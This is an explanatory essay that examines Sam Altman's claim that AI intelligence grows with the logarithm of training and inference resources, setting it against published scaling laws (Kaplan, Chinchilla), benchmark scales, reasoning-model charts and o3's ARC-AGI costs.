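# Sam Altman's claim that AI intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources

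## What Altman claimed in February 2025

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 9 February 2025 he published *Three Observations*, a short essay about the economics of artificial intelligence, on his personal blog. In the first observation, Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm keeps rising as its input grows, but more and more slowly. Some readers therefore take the claim as a promise that money will keep buying smarter machines, while others take it as an admission that each improvement will cost far more than the last.

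The base-10 logarithm of a million is 6, because six tens multiplied together make a million. If intelligence were the base-10 logarithm of the dollars spent on it, $1 million would buy 6 units, $10 million would buy 7 and $100 million would buy 8. The step from 6 to 7 would cost an extra $9 million, and the step from 7 to 8 an extra $90 million. Doubling the budget would add about 0.3 units, whatever the starting amount. Reaching *I* units would cost 10^*I* dollars, which is why people also describe the relation as exponential cost for linear gains.

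Two days after the essay appeared, Clark (2025) got the claim backwards in *OpenAI CEO*, a mailing list thread, taking Altman to mean that a small increase in computing power brings a big increase in intelligence. Another member, Brent Meeker, correctly replied the same day that a logarithm grows more slowly than the quantity inside it.

### The resources

Altman listed three resources: training compute, data and inference compute. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums or products of decimal numbers. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training compute is the calculation used to set them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and a program slightly adjusts the numbers to improve its next predictions. In a later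 stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the program adjusts the numbers according to whether it succeeded. Data is the material the model learns from.

Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses each time it answers a question, including any reasoning it writes out first. It has become a large part of the total cost. In August 2025, Altman described most of the capacity OpenAI was building as being for inference (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025).

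Training compute, data and inference compute are awkward to combine under a single logarithm. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference at every query. Data isn't measured in FLOP, and processing more of it takes more training compute. There is also more than one way to add the resources up. For example, a hypothetical developer might spend $100 million on training a model and $1 million on running it, then raise the running budget to $10 million. If intelligence is the base-10 log of total spending, the increase from $101 million to $110 million adds about 0.04 units. If intelligence is the sum of a separate base-10 log for each resource, the same change adds a full unit. Altman gave no formula that would decide between the two.

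### Shape, range and evidence

Altman made two other claims alongside the one about the logarithm, and any of the three could be true without the others. The logarithm describes only the shape of the curve. He also wrote that one can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", which is a claim about how far the curve extends. If returns were logarithmic from $1 million to $1 billion and flat after that, he would be right about the shape but wrong that more spending keeps producing gains.

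Altman pointed to scaling laws as evidence. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict a model's performance from the resources used. He called them "accurate over many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), but applying them to the next tenfold increase in spending is still extrapolation. The famous ones, which Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces, come from a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They describe loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and they are power laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies the loss by the same factor. Altman did not explain how falling loss translates into rising intelligence, and he cited no papers.

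Altman also did not name a unit of intelligence or say how many units a tenfold increase in resources would add. The missing unit is the more serious gap. If we can only rank models from less to more intelligent, we can turn any rising curve into a straight line against the log of compute by rescaling the intelligence axis. The logarithm would then reflect only our choice of scale. The claim can be proved wrong only if someone fixes the measure of intelligence beforehand.

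Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a broader version of this objection. Saying that intelligence rises linearly assumes a scale with equal steps, and Brock thinks nobody has justified that assumption. He compares intelligence to hardness on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one rank above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one rank above corundum and about four times as hard. The ranks therefore show which mineral is harder but not by how much. IQ has the same weakness, since a score only locates a person relative to a reference group.

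A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, proposes both a unit for intelligence and the constant that relates it to resources. In IQ tests that model each question separately, the chance of a right answer to a typical question rises from 10% to 90% over roughly 50 IQ points. An AI system's chance of success on a typical benchmark rises by the same amount over roughly one tenfold increase in effective training compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms). Equating these two spans gives about 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, with a range in the post of 25 to 100. At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take eighteen tenfold increases.

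The argument is ingenious, but the constant is still a guess. One commenter objected that benchmark designers deliberately choose a difficulty that models will not exhaust too soon, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. That seems a good objection, since the width of the curve is half of the calculation. The post also concedes that other scales of intelligence are formally just as valid, and that the advantage of the logarithmic one is its simplicity. Apparently no one has tested the argument directly by giving people and a range of models the same unpublished questions and comparing the curves.

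Altman's claim can still be tested by replacing "intelligence" with a particular score. One can then check whether that score rises by equal amounts with each tenfold increase in resources, though the result would apply only to that score.

### The argument about investment

Altman's second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is much faster than tenfold a year. His third was that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", meaning that each extra unit of intelligence multiplies the value by more than the previous one did.

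Altman's conclusion depends most on his third observation. In the dollar example, each unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If each unit also multiplies value by more than ten, the next one is always worth buying, which is why Altman wrote that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. If value rose only in proportion to intelligence, the logarithmic relationship would be a reason to stop investing, probably quite early. Altman offered no measurement of value in the essay, so the third observation is the least supported part of his argument.

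### The setting

The day after Altman published the essay, Siegler wrote in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that it was apparently a personal post but read like an official one from OpenAI. Altman thanked Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry for reviewing drafts.

Altman's claim also came after several news reports in late 2024 that larger models were disappointing the companies training them. According to Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, an OpenAI model called Orion matched GPT-4 with a fifth of its training done, but ended up improving on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It showed no consistent gain in coding. Google's latest Gemini was reportedly below internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed a new Claude. Foundation Capital is an investor summarizing other people's reports, and those reports gave no curve to compare with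 a scaling law. Still, Altman's phrase "continuous and predictable gains" reads like a response to them.

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. Both are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more inference compute. That is presumably why Altman wrote of the resources used to train *and run* a model. In *Winning the AI Race*, his testimony to a US Senate committee in May, Altman (2025) said that scaling had until recently depended mainly on training compute and data, and that OpenAI had since shown how to scale intelligence with inference compute too.

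In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that this figure challenged assumptions about what frontier AI requires. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model comparable to o1. The next day, Altman joined President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Within a week, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had lost about 17% of its market value.

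Investors had asked what the $500 billion was for when a training run could cost $5.6 million. The comparison is a poor one, since the smaller figure covers a single training run and the larger one covers years of data centres for both training and inference. *Three Observations* was in effect a reply to the investors, arguing that costs fall fast and that one should spend more anyway. In a podcast interview with *The Times* from about the same days, quoted in the newsletter The AI Corner, Altman guessed that the next such cluster would mean raising $5 trillion, a tenfold increase that amounts to one more unit on the logarithmic curve.

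### Earlier and later versions

According to the blog New Savanna, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already tied intelligence to processing power, using logarithmic scales, in his 1976 essay "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence". Altman had also said something similar in late 2024. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes him telling the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator that deep learning gets predictably better with scale, and that OpenAI's early faith in this was close to religious.

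The nearest precursor came less than two weeks before the essay, from Dario Amodei, who runs the competitor Anthropic and helped work out the 2020 scaling laws at OpenAI. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives the example of a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40%, and a $100 million model that solves 60%. This is a logarithm with a unit and a constant, 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in cost. The numbers are only illustrative, and the pattern can't continue past $10 billion, where the share reaches 100%. Even so, a claim of this form could be tested, unlike Altman's.

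Amodei also argued that cheap models fit this pattern. Better algorithms and hardware shift the whole curve, so a twofold improvement lets a company train the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million. Companies then spend the savings on a smarter model, because they value the added intelligence so highly. He guessed that such shifts cut the cost of training a given model by about a factor of four a year, which would make DeepSeek's low cost roughly what the trend predicted. R1 was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, a use so new that spending was still at the bottom of the logarithmic curve, where the tenfold increase needed for huge gains meant going from only $0.1 million to $1 million. Amodei expected that stage to pass quickly as companies moved towards spending hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on this kind of training.

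A shorter version of Altman's claim appeared ten days after his essay, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella* (2025). The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, where AI would create value. Nadella answered that if "intelligence is log of compute", a formulation he credited to "Sam and others", then whoever can do lots of compute wins big. He meant the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, including Microsoft. His version omits data and the word "roughly", and it doesn't separate training from inference.

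That does not follow from the logarithm. A company with ten times its rival's compute is one unit ahead on this curve, and whether that makes it a big winner depends on how much a unit is worth. Nadella's second argument is stronger. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and start further programs, will use a great deal of compute however slowly intelligence grows with it. He was also warier than Altman about spending without limit. He told Patel that supply and demand have to meet at some point, and he expected the industry to overbuild.

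Altman repeated the sentence almost word for word before the Senate on 8 May 2025. He no longer mentioned arbitrary amounts of money, and testified instead that further investment would lead to further gains. He also called the scaling laws "incredibly precise", whereas in February he had called them accurate.

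## Training: how the published scaling laws relate to a logarithm

In the scaling laws Altman relied on, loss falls as a power law of compute, whereas he claims that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. Over two or three tenfold increases in compute, a power law looks much like a logarithm, but over many the two curves diverge. How well the laws support his claim depends on the range of compute and on how one converts loss into intelligence.

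At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

### The 2020 power law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers) to 1.5 billion, and the training text ranged from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When nothing else limited the model, loss fell as a power of each resource. The exponent was −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for tokens and −0.050 for compute when it was allocated optimally. Varying the network's ratio of width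 to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

An exponent of −0.050 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Setting the starting loss to 1, six tenfold steps go like this:

| Compute | Loss | Drop in loss | 1/loss | Gain in 1/loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.14 |
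| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 1.58 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 1.78 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

With a true logarithm, every step would be the same size. Here the drops in loss slowly shrink, while the gains in 1/loss (the measure of accuracy that Forethought uses to argue that training scales badly) slowly grow. A logarithm approximates both fairly well over two or three steps, but not over six, because the last drop in loss is little more than half the first.

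Altman's sentence is exactly right if intelligence is measured as minus the logarithm of the loss. Taking the logarithm of both sides of a power law gives a straight line, so this measure rises by the same 0.115 with every tenfold increase in compute. Nothing in the data favours it over the other two measures.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that returns diminish with scale. They saw no sign of the trend leveling off, but knew it eventually had to, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Their recipe put most new compute into larger models and little into more text, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 9 × 10^23 FLOP), though these figures could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. They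 conjectured that language models of this type might reach their maximum performance at that point.

Forethought estimates that GPT-4's training used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times the central estimate. GPT-4 was still much better than its predecessors. The conjecture failed largely because the recipe it was based on was wrong.

### Chinchilla and the floor

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. The 2020 recipe made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier experiments' training schedule, which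 made short runs look worse than they could have been.

To check this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. The two models used the same compute, so the "resources" in Altman's sentence can't be compute alone.

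Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because the next word is often a matter of chance. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model penalty is 0.08 and the text penalty 0.16, giving a loss of about 1.94.

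These constants are less reliable than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as DeepMind researchers later confirmed, and the published constants were also rounded too coarsely. One sign of a problem was a reported uncertainty so small that achieving it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, while the old ones implied about 70.

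Putting both sets of constants into the formula gives these losses:

| | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times the compute, split evenly | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 100 times the compute, all on a larger model | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited model size, same text | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

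Raw loss matches a logarithm less well when the formula includes a floor. On the original constants, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07 and the second by 0.05, so the drops shrink by about 30% a step instead of 11%. Only the logarithm of the distance above the floor falls in equal steps, because each tenfold increase removes roughly the same share of that distance (29% on the original constants, a third on the new ones). Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that this distance might mean more than the loss itself, and that a small cut in it could bring a large improvement in quality. But nobody has observed the floor, and Chinchilla's estimated distance above it falls from 0.25 to 0.16 when the constants change.

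The rows for a larger model on the same text matter more for Altman's claim. Using a hundred times as much compute only to enlarge the model lowers the loss about as much as a tenfold increase split evenly between model size and text. With the original constants, no amount of compute used this way would get the loss below 1.85. (The formula assumes that the model sees each piece of text once.) Developers can keep buying chips, but they also need to find more text. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla did. Altman's claim therefore holds only if all the resources grow together, a condition he left out.

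Developers also depart from the recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more text. This gives a worse result per unit of training compute, but the model is cheaper to run.

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the 2020 law's way of linking model size and data. On one full set of training runs, it predicted larger models with about a third of the error of Chinchilla's formula, though it was hardly better at the most distant extrapolations. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, notes that the precision of all these fits holds within a specified model family, type of data and training procedure. Altman's claim is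 broader, since it covers every model and training method.

### From loss to scores

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do, and called for tests of whether lower loss leads to better results on useful tasks. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* says that scores on a single benchmark usually follow an S-curve, which most models climb within 0.5 to 2 tenfold increases in effective compute. If a benchmark took two tenfold increases to go from 10% to 90%, the scores at successive steps would be about 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The two middle gains are 40 points each, so anyone who tested models only in that range would find a perfect logarithm. Tests only at the bottom of the curve would show accelerating returns, and tests only at the top would show a plateau.

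A composite index can avoid the plateau by adding harder benchmarks as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, places models and benchmarks on one scale by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. Models' estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the method used no information about dates or compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year over the same period, according to an Epoch estimate that Forethought quotes. A logarithmic relationship would produce this pattern, in which the score rises by equal amounts as compute grows by equal factors.

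This is probably the best evidence for Altman's claim about training, but it is indirect. Algorithms improved over the same period, cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and newer models also gained from reinforcement learning and inference compute. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from training compute.

The shape of the trend also depends on Epoch's choice of scale. If Epoch replaced every capability and difficulty score with its exponential, and adjusted the formula to match, the new index would rank the models identically and predict the same benchmark results, but it would rise exponentially over time and as a power of compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, cautions that Epoch's index supports only comparisons between models and combines many abilities into one number, so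 a specialized model can score low even if it excels in its field. When the audit repeated its tests on two other popular scales, two of its three findings held on both, and the third held on only one.

How capability appears to grow with compute depends on how it is measured. METR, a research group that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a capability index rises by a fixed amount each time task length doubles, the index can follow a logarithm of compute while task length follows a power law, and both can correctly describe the same models.

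Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a similar comparison with human professionals. It offers two rough models of how much a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI, in addition to allowing more copies and some extra speed. In the first, the AI moves up by a fixed step of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. In the second, its rank improves by a fixed factor of 20, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. The first estimate is based partly on GPT-4, which scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams for humans and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

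If the standard deviation is that of the general population, 1.2 standard deviations would be 18 IQ points. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* proposes a much larger gain of 50 points per tenfold increase. The post also cites TrackingAI, in which models gained 15 to 20 IQ points a year on unpublished questions between early 2024 and mid-2026. The post estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so this result is closer to 18 points per tenfold increase than to 50. The post treats the result as an underestimate, because a model that is very uneven across questions gains more slowly on a whole test. That may be right, but TrackingAI is the only direct measurement the post cites, and it found less than half the gain the post proposes.

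### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which news reports in late 2024 had called Orion, on 27 February 2025, less than three weeks after Altman's essay. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and most of its improvement was meant to come from larger-scale pre-training. That should have made it a good test of Altman's claim, but OpenAI published neither its training compute nor its loss, so nobody outside the company can place it on a scaling curve. GPT-4.5 had more knowledge than GPT-4o but scored lower on competition mathematics than OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, so whether it supports the claim again depends on how intelligence is measured.

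The reported disappointment fits a logarithm better than it may seem. By Forethought's figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, or nearly two tenfold increases. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, its gain under a logarithm would be just over half the previous one. The published evidence doesn't show whether the real gain was smaller.

Later flagship models are a poor test of pre-training, since their makers also spent heavily on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, held that the "age of scaling" was over. According to Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, he thinks returns have started to flatten and extra compute no longer brings proportional jumps in capability. Extra compute never brings proportional jumps on a logarithmic curve, so his remark would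 count against Altman only if tenfold increases in compute had begun to bring smaller gains than before. The summary gives no measurements of that.

### Whether intelligence has equal steps

All of these conversions assume a scale of intelligence with equal steps, which Brock disputes. His test for whether something is a quantity comes from a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the instances of a quantity must be related "both ordinally and additively". Length meets this requirement because a two-metre rod is as long as two one-metre rods laid end to end. Showing that an attribute has this structure is a separate scientific task from building a test that assigns it numbers, and Michell accused psychologists of skipping it.

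The reply that Brock calls serious goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who scored high on one sort of mental test usually scored high on others. Spearman inferred that one common function lay behind them all. Something similar seems to hold for AI models, because otherwise Epoch could not fit so many benchmarks to a single scale.

The correlation is a good reason to think that "more intelligent" means something across different tests, but it gives little reason to think that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in intelligence. Stretching or squeezing the top of the scale would leave every model in the same order, and models that did well on one test would still tend to do well on the rest. So Spearman's reply supports ranking models, but Altman's claim of logarithmic growth depends on the distances between them. One can still choose a scale because it is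 useful, as Epoch has done, as long as one doesn't treat the straight line as a discovery about intelligence itself.

### Altman's October 2025 version

Altman appears to have revised his formula later that year. In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special* (2025), a podcast published on 31 October, Nadella credited him with the idea that intelligence is the log of compute. A speaker who is almost certainly Altman replied, "Unfortunately it's something closer to log of intelligence equals log of compute," and added that "we" might yet figure out better scaling laws. The transcript doesn't label the voices. A second machine transcript has "It was" instead of "equals" but otherwise agrees.

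Read literally, this is much more optimistic than the claim it corrects. If the logarithm of intelligence equals the logarithm of compute, then intelligence equals compute, and ten times the compute gives ten times the intelligence. A looser reading is that the two logarithms are proportional, which makes intelligence a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, as for 1/loss in the 2020 law, each tenfold increase in compute would raise intelligence by only 12%. Even that eventually outgrows a logarithm. After twenty tenfold increases, the power law would have multiplied intelligence by 10, compared with about 3.4 for a logarithm with the same first step.

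So "unfortunately" is puzzling. Altman may have been thinking of the usual graphs of scaling laws, which plot loss with logarithms on both axes. On those graphs, a straight line with a shallow slope does mean slow progress. He may also have misspoken. Or he may have had a different scale of intelligence in mind, since the exponential of a score that grows with the logarithm of compute is a power of compute. In that case both of his formulas could describe the same models. The recording doesn't make clear which he meant.

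## Reinforcement learning and inference: what extra compute buys

Altman's formula fits the published charts of reasoning models more directly than the pre-training laws. These charts plot test scores instead of loss, and over much of their range the scores rise by about the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute.

A reasoning model can use inference compute to produce a longer chain of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. It can also make many separate attempts at the same problem. This requires a way to pick the best attempt, such as testing the answers with a program, scoring them with a second model, or taking a vote.

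### OpenAI's o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, plotted accuracy on AIME, a contest for the best American high-school mathematicians, against RL compute in one graph and inference compute in another. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, and a straight line means that accuracy grows with the logarithm of compute. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord objected that this kind of axis makes slow progress look healthy. On an ordinary axis, the line would keep flattening as compute increased.

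OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord read each axis as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute, or about 30 points per tenfold increase for inference and about 17 for RL. In November, his *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduced a later OpenAI version of the graphs whose axes had relative numbers, which confirmed the factor of 100.

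The training graph covers only RL compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that if the axis showed total training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pre-training. RL was probably about 1% of the total at the time, so a graph against total training compute would have risen almost vertically. Altman's phrase "resources used to train" a model would normally mean the total.

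The return also depends on how the model uses the extra inference compute. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per question, 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Those gains are only 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in attempts, partly because a starting score of 74% left little room to improve.

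### Repeated attempts and the S-curve

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to run the same model repeatedly on the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this up to 10,000 times per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. Coverage often grew almost in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as o1's accuracy did, even though no attempt built on earlier ones.

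Higher coverage improves the score only if something can recognize the right answer, as unit tests do for software. Brown and colleagues used a hundred times the compute on word problems from a mathematics benchmark, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the score with the best method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The straight line comes largely from the mix of problems in the test. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it has a 20% chance of solving it within 22 attempts and an 80% chance within 160. So for a single problem, a sevenfold increase covers the climb that took a factor of 100 on the o1 chart. Now imagine a test of four problems, which a model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts:

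| Attempts per problem | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | |
| 10 | 19% | 16 |
| 100 | 43% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 23 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 9 |

Each tenfold increase brings one more problem within reach, so the middle of the curve is nearly straight. Because scores stop at 100%, the full curve is S-shaped, like the one for training compute. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this account on 128 mathematics problems. The chance of failing any one problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but a few very hard problems made the average chance of failure fall more slowly, as a power law.

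A straight line is therefore weak evidence about intelligence as such, since a test whose questions were all about equally hard would produce a steep step instead. Percentages can also hide progress near 100%. METR (2026) suggests counting the "nines" of reliability, so that going from 90% to 99% is as large a gain as going from 99% to 99.9%. This scale has no ceiling, and it suits tasks where even rare failures do serious damage.

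### How much RL matches how much inference

The RL line on the o1 chart is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord found a similar slope in a graph from the launch of o3, where 10,000 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o3, which had about ten times the RL compute of o1, needed about a third of the tokens for the same score. This is consistent with the slopes, because a tenfold increase in RL compute should match half a tenfold increase in inference compute on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about three.

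Ord then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pre-training compute. Matching that jump with inference would take about 1,000 times more compute, according to two earlier estimates. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives a million times for RL. This step is much less reliable because it combines ratios from different tasks, and one of the two inference estimates comes from AI systems that play board games.

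Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied that the RL data consist of only a few points, read off graphs with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had already dealt with the missing numbers, at least in relative terms, but not with the scarcity of points. Epoch's better objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they make a steeper slope plausible for later models but don't show that any company achieved it.

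The same experiments also suggest a ceiling. They fit the score with an S-curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where *C* is RL compute, *R₀* the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C_mid* the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares this with a plain logarithm, R₀ + B log(C/C_ref), where C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Both formulas fit the training runs almost perfectly, so a good fit can't tell a developer whether the ceiling is near. Extrapolation was highly reliable in mathematics only up to twice the compute, and less so in coding and planning. Altman's "predictable gains" would need forecasts over factors of ten.

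### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer pays for RL only once, as part of training, but RL also tends to raise the cost of inference on every query, because much of its benefit comes from teaching a model to reason at greater length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 points when the reasoning was the same length, and reasoning up to 30 times longer added another 28. On graduate-level science questions, the corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points.

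Whether more RL or more inference is cheaper depends on how much RL a company already does and how many queries it answers. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training, $1 million of it on RL, and $200 million on answering queries. Ten times as much RL costs another $9 million. By Ord's ratio, tripling the length of every answer brings the same gain but costs another $400 million. If RL already takes up half of the training budget, ten times as much costs another $450 million, more than the longer answers would. Ord took a chart from xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as a sign that Grok 4 had reached that level in July 2025, and concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. RL would still be cheaper for a company that answers many more queries.

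Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which models with a tenth of the training compute needed ten times as many tokens for the same score. Past a certain point, more tokens gave a model no further gain, and Epoch researchers had found that extra training without extra inference also brings diminishing returns. These limits are a problem for simple readings of Altman's sentence, because a logarithm of total spending, or a sum of separate logarithms, would let a developer make up for any shortage of one resource with enough of the other.

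Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often more efficient than more RL on tasks a model can already solve, but doubts that the cost will stay high. It estimates that the price of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend.

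### What o3 cost on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known case of high-compute inference is o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that an early o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The higher score took 172 times as much compute, so each tenfold increase added only about 5 points.

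OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models, and it changed the estimate twice:

| Estimate | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro prices | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro prices | about $27 | $4,560 |

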